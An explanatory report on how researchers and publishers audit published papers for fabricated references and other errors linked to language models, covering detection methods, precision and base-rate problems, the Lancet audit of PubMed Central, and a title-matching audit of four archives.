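# Auditing published research papers for errors introduced by AI: methods, costs and limits

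## What is checked, who checks it, and why rare errors are hard to count

A research paper lists the earlier works it uses, attributes findings to them in the text, and reports its own findings in tables and statistics. Since about 2023, many authors have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search for literature, format bibliographies and draft text, and some of the models' mistakes have appeared in published papers. Editors, publishers and independent researchers have responded by auditing the literature. They run software that flags possible errors in large numbers of papers, then decide by hand which flags are right.

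The audits look for three kinds of error. A fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist. Morley, in *The fake citation landscape*, gives an example from a published paper, which cites T. Holder and co-authors for "Momentum-space topology in materials", *Nature Communications*, 2021. A Tobias Holder has indeed published in that journal on related topics, but the journal contains no such article. (Morley heads product at Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checking.)

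A misreported result is a figure or finding that conflicts with the data or calculation behind it. One appears in the abstract of *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), a paper about AI errors. The abstract gives the share of error-free citations for one disorder as 20 of 34 (59%), while the results section gives 10 of 34 (29%). The paper's table confirms the lower figure, with 3 correct citations in one review and 7 in the other. Nothing suggests that a language model caused the error.

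A claim is unsupported if the source cited for it exists but does not contain what the paper attributes to it. Suppose a later author cites Linardon and colleagues as evidence that a fifth of the references in psychology journals are fake. The source is real and includes the figure of 19.9%, but that figure describes references that a chatbot produced on request. The experiment did not examine any journal's reference lists.

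Software can detect some of these errors more easily than others. To check whether a cited work exists, it mostly just has to look the work up. It can detect a wrong result only if the paper also prints the numbers needed to recompute or contradict it, as happened with the 20 and the 10. This method misses an error that is consistent throughout the paper. To catch an unsupported claim, the checker needs the full text of the source and has to judge what both the claim and the source passage mean. Most of the large audits therefore deal with references.

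### How a language model produces a false reference

A model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes any other sentence, by producing text that is probable given its training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the result is so often wrong. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but it learns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, only if it sees them often enough. The paper argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

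The argument relates generating statements to a simpler task, sorting them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting if we count as valid every statement to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which this sorter misclassifies statements, provided that false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. When facts follow no pattern and are missing from the training text, no sorter can separate true statements about them from false ones, so the model must generate errors too. The volume, pages and author list of an obscure article seem to be facts of this kind. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong.

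Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". But most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

If this account is right, models should do better on famous papers than on obscure ones, and they do. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, had GPT-4.1 recommend 100 computer-science papers and checked each by hand. Among the 81 that existed at least in part, the details were more accurate for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Beyond about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the entry almost word for word. In other cases, it tended to combine parts of real references. When asked about a marketing technique, it returned a nonexistent article with the surnames of real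 marketing scholars and the name of a real journal, which is known as a chimeric reference.

The sample is small and covers one model, but a much larger experiment, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), also found that some details are far harder to recall than others. It collected 108,000 references from nine openly available models, which got author names wrong most often. When the prompt asked for fifteen references at once, every model got the authors right in fewer than 14% of them, and accuracy dropped sharply after the first two.

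Newer models still fabricate references to research papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half of the prompts and declined the rest. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai statutes, Claude Fable 5.2 invented only one of the 4,940 sections it cited from memory. That result may not carry over to research papers, because a statute book is a short, closed list that other texts quote often, while most papers are neither famous nor often quoted.

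Giving the model the real records helps most to prevent invented citations. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models that chose their citations from a list of actual papers invented at most 1.2% of them. Giving the model only identifiers does not protect as well. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary in *PNAS* whose authors had the PubMed IDs (record numbers in the main biomedical index) of the papers they wanted to cite. They asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the IDs into formatted references and did not check the results. Most of the dozen or so references in the published commentary match nothing in public databases.

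The wording of a prompt can also affect which kind of error a chatbot makes. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) examined 36 documents from four chatbots. They found more invalid references when the prompt set strict citation requirements, and more unsupported claims when it set none.

### A laboratory measurement

In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues, psychologists at Deakin University in Australia, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write six literature reviews, each with at least 20 citations. The reviews covered three mental disorders, with one general review and one on digital treatments for each. The team then searched for every cited work, first in Google Scholar and other databases, and finally in the journal issue where it should have appeared.

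GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 references, or 19.9%. It fabricated 6% of the references on major depression, which has a vast literature, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. This pattern is consistent with Niimi's findings on famous and obscure papers. Of the 141 references to real works, 64 had at least one wrong bibliographic detail, such as the year or volume.

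The most useful finding for auditors concerns DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers register for articles and that should lead to the article's record. GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of its fabricated references. Of these, 21 (64%) led to an unrelated paper and 12 led nowhere. Among the real references, the team could judge the DOI for 135, and 51 of those were incorrect. A program that tests only whether a DOI works would therefore accept most of these fabricated references and wrongly flag some real papers. Morley found both situations in published articles too.

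The 19.9% fabrication rate applies to one model under one kind of prompt. Two of the six reviews contained 21 of the 35 fabrications, so another six reviews could easily have given a different total. The rate is not an estimate of how many false references reach print, which also depends on how many authors take references from a model and who checks them afterwards.

### Who checks, and when

Authors have the first chance to catch a false reference, but many do not check. Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Those who do check can still miss one. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who later led an audit of biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot had added a nonexistent source to a commentary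 while polishing it. Topaz checked the references and missed the error, but the journal's editor found it.

Editors can check references at submission, when a false one is easiest to remove. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, describes a two-step routine in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). Plagiarism software compares a manuscript's references with published bibliographies, and Johnston then looks up by hand those that match only partly or oddly. Some publishers also run their own automated checks at this stage.

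After publication, checking is done by the publishers' research-integrity teams, who can question the authors and ask for evidence. They often act on a report from outside. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited a garbled version of one of his preprints. He reported it on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist, samples references from the publishers' registry Crossref, looks for DOIs that fail or do not match, and checks them by hand. He has reported more than 500 papers on PubPeer. Outside researchers also run the large audits. They can choose their own sample and publish a count, but they cannot see the authors' drafts or correct anything themselves.

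### The steps of a reference audit

Nearly all reference audits follow the same steps. The software first extracts the reference list from the paper. This is easy if the publisher supplies structured text, but error-prone if there is only a PDF, because a column break can cut an entry in two. The software then splits each entry into authors, title, year, journal and DOI. If part of the journal's name ends up in the title field, the search that follows may fail to find a work that exists.

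The next step is to look up the references in one or more bibliographic databases (searchable indexes of publications), such as Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and PubMed. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two main ways to do this. The *Lancet* audit resolved each DOI or PubMed ID and checked whether the record matched the reference, which leaves out references without an identifier. An audit of four paper archives searched by title instead. This method includes references without identifiers, but it can't match real books, reports or regional journal articles that the databases don't index, so an unmatched reference may still be real.

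The software then compares the reference with the best match it has found. Someone must choose how much difference to allow, because honest authors shorten titles, translate them, or cite the preprint of an article that has since appeared in a journal. The software flags any reference that differs by more than the allowed amount.

The last step is adjudication by a person. The *Nature* journalists Naddaf and Quill tried the link or DOI first, then a web search, then the archive of the cited journal, and they kept a separate category for references they could not check at all. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, shows how much the earlier steps leave to sort out. Its first matching step left 904 candidates that seemed to cite venues in the field. A title search in a second database, Semantic Scholar, found matches for nearly three quarters of them, leaving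 239. The auditors then searched for these repeatedly by hand and counted a reference as hallucinated only if they found no valid record and the entry also contained verifiably false details.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

A check's precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, and its recall is the share of all real errors that it flags. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents, after establishing by hand that 33 were bad and 71 were good. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

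| Tool | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 97% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 94% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 88% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 73% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 55% |

A precision of around 50% sounds tolerable: an editor who looks up two flagged references finds, on average, one real problem. But almost a third of the references in this test were bad, and "bad" included wrong details as well as nonexistent works. In the published literature fabricated references are thousands of times rarer, and precision falls with them. If *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *r* the recall and *f* the share of good references that the check wrongly flags, then

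precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The *Lancet* audit checked about 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones, roughly one in 24,000. Suppose a check caught every fabricated reference and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the real ones, far below the 28% wrongly flagged by even the most accurate tool in the table on this measure. It would still produce about 97,000 false flags alongside some 4,000 true ones, so only 4% of its flags would be right. An auditor who published the raw number of flags would overstate the number of fabricated references twenty-five-fold. For at least half of the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one in 24,000 real references.

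Topaz told 林 that false positives, correct references flagged as errors, were for this reason the hardest technical problem of the *Lancet* project. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which corrects an earlier version's inflated estimate, states that the instrument's own errors must be smaller than the effect it is meant to measure. Auditors try to meet this condition by counting a reference as fabricated only if it fails several different look-ups and then a human search. Each check also discards some real fabrications, which lowers recall. The drop is hard to measure because, outside a prepared test set, nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Strict audits therefore tend to produce lower bounds, while loose ones can overestimate the number of errors by an order of magnitude.

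### Errors without a known cause

Confirming that a reference is fabricated does not show how it arose. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one nonexistent article back to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and warns that Google Scholar helps such references spread by creating records for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. People also garble references when they copy them. Springer Nature's research-integrity director, Chris Graf, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had been able to document how errors arose in production, for example through a translation tool. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship slots on papers, contribute an unknown share, and they may use language models themselves. Asking the authors does not always help. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors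 for fake references* (2026), Taylor & Francis withdrew an editorial in November 2026 after its authors, who included the journal's own editors, could not account for its false references. The evidence that language models are responsible is strong mainly for groups of papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reports a sharp rise in nonexistent references after the models came into wide use, most pronounced in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording shows signs of AI use. Occasionally a single reference contains a clue, such as the invented researchers named Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen that Maiberg (2026) describes in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*. Usually, though, only an admission like that of the *PNAS* authors settles where a particular false reference came from.

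## The Lancet's audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a three-page letter, *Fabricated citations*, in which Maxim Topaz, Nir Roguin and three colleagues counted the fabricated references in a large part of the biomedical literature. *Fabricated citations* does not establish how these references arose. Topaz began looking into the problem after a chatbot added a nonexistent source to his own commentary. He said that nobody had yet measured how many such references pass peer review and get published.

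The team took its papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free full-text archive. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives the sample as 2,471,758 papers from January 1, 2023 to February 18, 2026, with 125,615,773 references. Topaz told 林 that the sample had to be large because the errors are rare. At the rate the team found for 2023, a thousand papers would most likely contain no fabricated references.

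### How the system checked a reference

The team worked from structured text (XML files) rather than PDFs. It kept only the references that carried a PubMed ID, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). This left 97.1 million references and excluded the other 23%. (Badalova and Mayr describe the criterion as a DOI or a PubMed ID, but HealthDay and Practical Neurology both give the PubMed ID alone.)

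*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota, describes the next steps. The system retrieved the record for a reference's ID from PubMed and Crossref and scored how closely its text matched the reference. For example, if a reference named a trial of a surgical technique but its ID led to a paper about kidney stones, the score would be low and the system would flag the reference.

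A shortened title or a wrong ID can also cause such a flag, so the system passed the flags through a series of filters. One filter used a language model to "distinguish genuine fabrications from formatting discrepancies such as informally abbreviated titles", according to the letter, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). A similarity score can be as low for a heavily shortened title as for an invented one, because few words match in either case. A language model can often match the shortened title to the full one, but it can also accept an invented title as a loose version of a real one on the same topic.

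The system then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If a title turned up in any of them, the team recorded a reference error, meaning a real work cited with the wrong identifier. If it turned up in none, the team counted the reference as fabricated.

Two kinds of fabricated reference can pass this test. A chimeric reference that combines a real title with invented authors passes because the title exists. A fabricated reference that several papers have cited may have one of the Google Scholar entries that Tay warns about, and it would have passed unless the team disregarded such entries.

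### What the 91% precision covers

Independent reviewers checked a sample of 500 records, and the team put the system's precision at 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it called fabricated were fabricated. The interview with 林 gives the figure as the system's accuracy, which is the share of all references it judged correctly. At 91% accuracy, the system would have misjudged almost nine million of the 97.1 million references.

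If the 500 records were a random sample of the references that the system classed as fabricated, then about 360 of the 4,046 in the final count are real works, give or take 100 for sampling error. The system would then have wrongly classed about one in 270,000 real references as fabricated. That is far below the rate of one in 24,000 at which half of the references it classed as fabricated would be real.

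Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings "serious" but told Retraction Watch that "we are lacking considerable details about the methods". Flemyng thinks confidence in the result depends less on the headline number than on how the team designed and validated the system, how it corrected errors, and whether others could reproduce the work. For example, the estimate of 360 wrong verdicts holds only if the team drew the 500 records at random from the right group, and if the reviewers searched hard enough to find an obscure work that four databases had missed.

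Topaz has since told 林 in general terms that a language model does the first screening and independent people then check the results. This confirms that people took part, but it is not detailed enough for anyone to repeat the audit.

Most discussion of the method has so far taken place outside *The Lancet*. A commentary printed alongside the letter, by the former medical-journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, is about the responsibility of authors and whether journals should retract the affected papers. In July 2026 Sabine Kleinert, the deputy editor who oversees research integrity for the *Lancet* journals, answered questions from 林 about the letter. Kleinert said that existing tools cannot always recognize realistic references written by AI, and that publishers should work together to improve detection methods. The published interview does not cover how Topaz's team validated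 its system.

### The rise since 2023

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. By the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on nearly all of these papers. (Retraction Watch gives 4,406, which transposes two digits. The university's announcement, Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), gives the correct figure.) Over the whole period, about one paper in 880 was affected, but the rate changed greatly. The third column of the table converts the shares in the second column.

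| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (fourth quarter only) |
| January 1 to February 18, 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The letter's most widely quoted result, an increase of more than twelvefold, refers to the last column. The share of papers affected grew less, sixfold from 2023 to 2025 and tenfold from 2023 to early 2026. The two measures differ because a typical affected paper contained about 1.1 fabricated references in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026. Readers of a news report that gives the twelvefold figure beside the shares of papers, as Retraction Watch's does, may mistakenly conclude that papers with a fabricated reference have become twelve times as common.

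If the system wrongly flagged real references as fabricated at a steady rate, its mistakes made the proportional increase look smaller than it was. Spread evenly over the sample, 360 mistakes come to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. Subtracting them leaves about 2.5 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 55 in early 2026, an increase of more than twentyfold. The mistakes could have exaggerated the growth only if they became much more frequent over time. That might happen if recent papers cite many new works that the databases have not yet indexed, but it would take a great many such cases to account for a change of this size.

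Columbia Nursing's monthly chart shows that the rate of fabricated references stayed at about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and began to rise sharply in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues link this rise to the spread of language models, which became widely available in late 2022 and 2023. Biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the researchers expect papers written with AI to appear in the archive from mid-2024 onward.

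The dates fit only loosely. A publication delay of 200 days, counted from the end of 2022, ends in mid-2023, when the rate was still flat. Reaching mid-2024 requires counting from the end of 2023, which assumes that researchers took a year to adopt the new tools or spent many months writing before they submitted. Both are plausible, but the publication delay explains only about half a year of the gap. The audit also starts in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already public, so the low rate of 2023 has to substitute for a measurement from before language models came into wide use.

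The letter lists the uncritical use of AI, paper mills and intentional misconduct as possible sources of fabricated references. It adds that more paper-mill activity and changes in how the archive indexes journals may have contributed to the rise. Topaz said these causes reinforce one another, since references from a chatbot or a paper mill reach print only because journals do not check them.

### Which papers contained them

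Review articles did worse than other papers, with a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6, a difference of 57%. These rates must be shares of papers with at least one fabricated reference, although in the interview with 林 they appear as numbers of fabricated references. The whole audit found 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, so if the rates counted references, about 95% of the papers would have to be reviews. The overall share of papers with at least one fabricated reference was 11.4 per 10,000, which is consistent with the rates if about one paper in eight was a review.

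Reviews have longer reference lists, as Topaz pointed out to 林, so they have more chances to include at least one false entry. If the reviews in the sample had about 57% more checkable references than the other papers, a reference in a review was no more likely to be fabricated than one elsewhere. Topaz also suggested that researchers use AI most often when they have to summarize a large literature, which would make each reference in a review more likely to be fabricated. A rate per paper cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

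Errors in reviews can spread further because people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews of the evidence. Topaz said in Columbia's announcement that the discovery "directly impacts patients". Topaz was more cautious with 林, explaining that the team did not follow any patients and could not say how much harm fabricated references had done.

The system found only one or two fabricated references in 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers, or 91% (a figure unrelated to the system's 91% precision). The other 246 papers had at least three each, or at least 738 in total. They had at most 1,482, because the 2,564 papers account for at least one each of the 4,046 fabricated references. Fewer than a tenth of the affected papers therefore contained between 18% and 37% of all the fabricated references.

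The letter's most extreme example is a 2025 paper in an open-access cancer journal on ways of joining the ureters to the bowel. The system could check 30 of the paper's references, and 18 of those were fabricated. According to the letter, as quoted by CIDRAP, each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists as authors and was dated 2023 or 2024. A reviewer who knew the field would have recognized the names and might well have had no reason to look further.

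In another case, the same two people were core authors of 11 papers that one surgical journal published in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a paper mill, a form of organized fraud. Topaz told 林 that such series were more worrying than any single bad paper.

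Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* analysis "simplistic" because it counts all of these references alike. A fabricated reference may supply the data behind a conclusion, or it may be cited in the introduction for a claim that everyone already accepts. Hosseini and David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, had drawn this distinction in a paper two months earlier.

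Topaz accepts the distinction when judging individual papers, and puts the paper with 18 fabricated references in a different class from one with a single incidental fabrication. Many of the papers with one or two, Topaz says, "are likely honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools without verifying the output". But the number of fabricated references in a paper is a poor guide to how much they matter. One may support the main argument, while several may support only a remark about how common a disease is. To meet Hosseini's objection, someone would have to read the passages around the 4,046 references and classify each reference's role. That would be far less work than the audit, and would give a much better measure of the danger to medicine than the total does.

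Hosseini also criticized the audit's choice of error, telling Retraction Watch that nonexistent references are "low-hanging fruit" and that the bigger problem is AI-generated references that point to real works but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. The audit's method cannot detect a biased selection of sources, and it does not flag real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. These gaps limit what the count can show about AI's overall effect on the literature, but they do not make the count wrong.

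The fabricated references were spread unevenly among publishers. On a website about the audit, the team reports that one publisher had more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals. Topaz declined to name it, because comparing publishers would be misleading without adjusting for the number and type of papers each has in PubMed, but said the problem was concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers. A Retraction Watch reader remarked that this is perhaps unsurprising, since the audit examined only open-access articles. The sample can show that some open-access publishers do much worse than others, but not how open-access papers compare with paywalled ones.

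### The references left out

The system did not check about 28.5 million references that had no PubMed ID. Many of these must be real works that PubMed does not index, but one would also expect to find fabricated references among them, because an article that does not exist has no PubMed ID of its own. A fabricated reference could enter the count only if it carried another paper's ID.

Such an ID can come from the language model that invented the reference. Another Retraction Watch reader, in an unsigned comment, argues that it can also be added later. Few journals ask authors for PubMed IDs, the reader says, so publishers or PubMed Central itself probably add most of them with software that matches each reference to the closest record. Software that is too lenient gives a fabricated reference the ID of a real paper with a similar title, while strict software finds no match and adds no ID.

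The comment includes no data on how often this happens. If the reader is right, the audit mostly counted fabricated references that matching software had mistaken for something real, and missed those that the software had correctly failed to match. The count would then depend partly on how lenient the software was, so a publisher that switched to a more lenient program would seem to have more fabricated references even if its authors had changed nothing. This could affect comparisons between publishers, and the trend over time if matching practices changed between 2023 and 2026. It seems unlikely to explain most of a twelvefold rise unless large publishers all changed their software at about the same time.

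Fabricated references without an ID could add considerably to the total. If they were as common as among references with an ID, the total would rise by about 1,200, to about 5,200. At ten times that rate, it would rise by nearly 12,000, to about 16,000. The audit provides no way to tell which figure is closer.

The same reader gives an example of an article that such an audit would miss. A materials-science article from 2025 cites at least nine works that appear not to exist. One lists its authors as "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", standard placeholder names in English, and none of the nine DOIs works. The reader found the article by searching reference lists for entries with both names, and the same search turned up more than 300 other suspicious articles. Nobody has reported checking whether those suspicions are correct, so they remain unconfirmed. The 2025 article is behind a paywall and its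 journal is not in PubMed Central, either of which would have excluded it from the audit.

Topaz and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Practical Neurology lists three that they concede in the letter: the audit excluded references without PubMed IDs, covered only the open-access part of the archive, and estimated precision but not recall in its validation. Topaz told CBS News that the count was "just the tip of the iceberg", referring to other fields of research.

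The missing recall figure is the most serious of these gaps, because without it nobody can say how far the true number of fabrications exceeds 4,046, even among the references that the system checked. Reviewers could measure recall by hand-checking references that the system accepted, but with one known fabrication in every 24,000 references, they might have to look up tens of thousands to find a single one that it missed. A more practical test would be to plant several hundred fabricated references, each with an ID that belongs to another paper, among real ones and count how many the system catches. This would show how many fabrications the language-model filter discards, but it would not cover references without an ID.

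The total of 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum for one archive, even after subtracting a few hundred mistakes. The evidence for a steep rise is stronger than the evidence for any particular level, since a method that misses most fabricated references can still detect an increase if it misses a similar share each year. The audit may have missed a great many. Yin searched by title, and so did not depend on identifiers, and reached a far higher estimate for the same archive.

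## Counting the excess of untraceable references in four archives

The *Lancet* audit could detect a fabricated reference only if the reference had a PubMed ID. A second large audit, also from May 2026, needed only a title. Yin, an information scientist at Cornell University, and five colleagues, including lead authors Zhenyue Zhao and Yihe Wang, collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and estimated how many were hallucinated. For PubMed Central, the archive that both audits cover, they estimated that 0.27% of references were hallucinated in August 2025. The *Lancet* team had found 0.004% over three years, about one sixty-fifth as much.

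The other three archives hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. arXiv covers physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv covers biology, and SSRN covers the social sciences and law. The team took a random 10% of recent papers from PubMed Central and left out preprints. The data begin in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released, and the estimates run to August 2025.

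### Matching by title

In their search, Zhao, Wang and colleagues first set aside the 18.2% of references that give no title (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*). Such references are common in parts of physics, so the audit covers those fields poorly.

The software then searched for each remaining title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and retrieved the 20 most similar records. It accepted a record if the two titles differed by at most three single-character edits, or if turning one title into the other meant inserting or deleting a number of characters no greater than a tenth of their combined length. It also accepted a record if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one and the shorter had at least ten letters or digits. This found a match for 95.1% of the references.

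The team looked at the rest by hand and found that many were not academic works or had wrongly extracted titles. It therefore used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove references to news articles, government reports, theses and the like, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. The model then extracted the titles again from the raw text where it was available, and a second search of the index left 1.54% unmatched.

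The team searched Google Scholar last. It accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar had a record of the work itself, or if at least three other papers listed the work in their references. It counted a reference as unmatched only if this search and all the earlier ones had failed.

These rules favor the reference in doubtful cases. "Deep learning", for example, is the full title of a famous review article. An invented article called "Deep learning for regional crop insurance" begins with those words, so it would pass if the index returned the review among its 20 candidates. A chimeric reference with a real title and invented authors also passes, as in the *Lancet* audit.

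### Subtracting ordinary error

Even after these steps, the software failed to find a small and fairly steady share of the references in papers from 2020 to late 2022. Most of these failures seem to come from formatting faults and real works that the databases do not index. The team treats this share as the method's ordinary error rate, assumes it would have stayed the same without language models, and counts only the excess above it.

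Suppose the papers that an archive received in November 2022 contained 100,000 references, and the software could not find 300 of them, or 0.30%. In a later month the papers contain 200,000 references, and the software cannot find 1,380, or 0.69%. At the old rate it would have missed 600. The excess is 780 references, or 0.39%, and this is the number that the team calls hallucinated. Nothing in the calculation shows which of the 1,380 they are. All one can give is a probability for each. If ε is the excess rate and *u* the earlier rate, the probability that an unmatched reference is hallucinated is

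*p* = ε / (ε + *u*),

which in this example is 0.39/0.69, or about 57%.

The team estimates ε with a regression that also includes a constant for each journal or other venue cited. Without these constants, the estimate of hallucinated references could rise just because authors in 2025 cited more regional journals that the databases cover badly, even if every reference was real. The regression avoids this by comparing references to the same venue at different dates. For PubMed Central, the team also dropped references to venues that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, because many unmatched references there pointed to real articles in non-English journals. This removes false positives, but it also removes any hallucinated reference that names an invented journal.

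The estimate is too high if ordinary errors became more common after 2022. They may have to some extent, because the databases had years to index the works that a 2021 paper cites, but only months to index the newest works cited in a paper from August 2025. To test the estimates, five graduate students and three undergraduates searched the web, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references per archive from the third quarter of 2025. In all four archives, the share they judged nonexistent matched the share the formula predicts, within sampling error. With 100 references, that error is about ten percentage points either way, so a large increase in ordinary errors is unlikely, but the check would not reveal a modest one.

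### Rates and totals

| Archive | Papers | References | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Dividing each monthly count by its rate gives the total number of references it was drawn from. For PubMed Central this is about 3 million, so the 8,140 must be an estimate for the whole archive, not just the sample. SSRN has by far the highest rate but contributes just 6% of the monthly total because it has only about 40,000 references.

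The team's most widely quoted figure, 146,932 hallucinated references in the four archives in 2025, is partly a forecast. The data stop in August, so the team projected the last four months by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly counts. August's total was 12,738. If no earlier month was higher, January to August contributed at most about 102,000, so at least 45,000 of the 146,932, or 31%, come from the projection. The *Lancet* audit gives some support for the projection, since the rate it found was still rising in early 2026.

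In all four archives the steepest growth begins in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. This matches the *Lancet* data, where Topaz and colleagues attribute part of the lag to slow publication. But preprints usually appear within days, and the rise in arXiv and bioRxiv started no earlier, so slow journals cannot be the main reason. Yin and colleagues suggest that authors began to generate citations in large numbers only when chatbots gained web search and could act as research assistants. This is possible, but models that work from real records invent far fewer references than models that write from memory. The explanation therefore works only if the new tools searched badly or got many more authors into the habit of taking references from a model. The audit has no data on which tools the authors used.

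In most affected papers, only a small share of the references are unmatched. In arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN is the exception, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points, so papers with mostly unmatched references are a noticeable part of the problem there. The team concludes that the data refute a "few bad apples" account. The data do show that the problem is not confined to a few papers, but it is less certain that many people are responsible, because a paper mill could put one or two hallucinated references into each of several hundred papers.

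Two comparisons link the excess to language models. Rates were highest in computer science and the social sciences, where AI-assisted writing is reportedly common. The team also ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 127,182 arXiv abstracts. Subfields with higher-scoring abstracts had higher rates of hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.441), as did individual papers with higher scores. A second method, which estimates AI use from word frequencies, gave a correlation of 0.363 across subfields.

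A correlation of 0.441 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. It would probably not be much higher even if language models produced the entire excess, because authors can use a chatbot to polish an abstract without ever asking it for a reference. Fast-growing subfields may also attract both AI users and careless newcomers, which would raise the correlation. Still, the correlation and the timing together make language models the most likely main cause of the excess.

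### Who cites them and who gets the credit

For each paper with an unmatched reference, the team chose a comparison paper from the same month and field in which every reference had a match. It then counted the papers each last author had published by the end of 2022. Last authors who cited hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers in arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer in SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Because some unmatched references are real, these figures weight each one by the probability *p*. Papers with one author or a small team also had much higher rates of hallucinated references than papers with large teams.

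By 2025 the difference in output had largely disappeared. These authors' output had grown 1.9-fold in arXiv and 3.1-fold in SSRN relative to the comparison group. Yin and colleagues see this as consistent with AI helping inexperienced or careless researchers to publish more. But output also grows this way when people start a career. A doctoral student who wrote nothing before 2023 and two papers in 2025 has closed much of the gap with an established professor, whether or not the student used AI.

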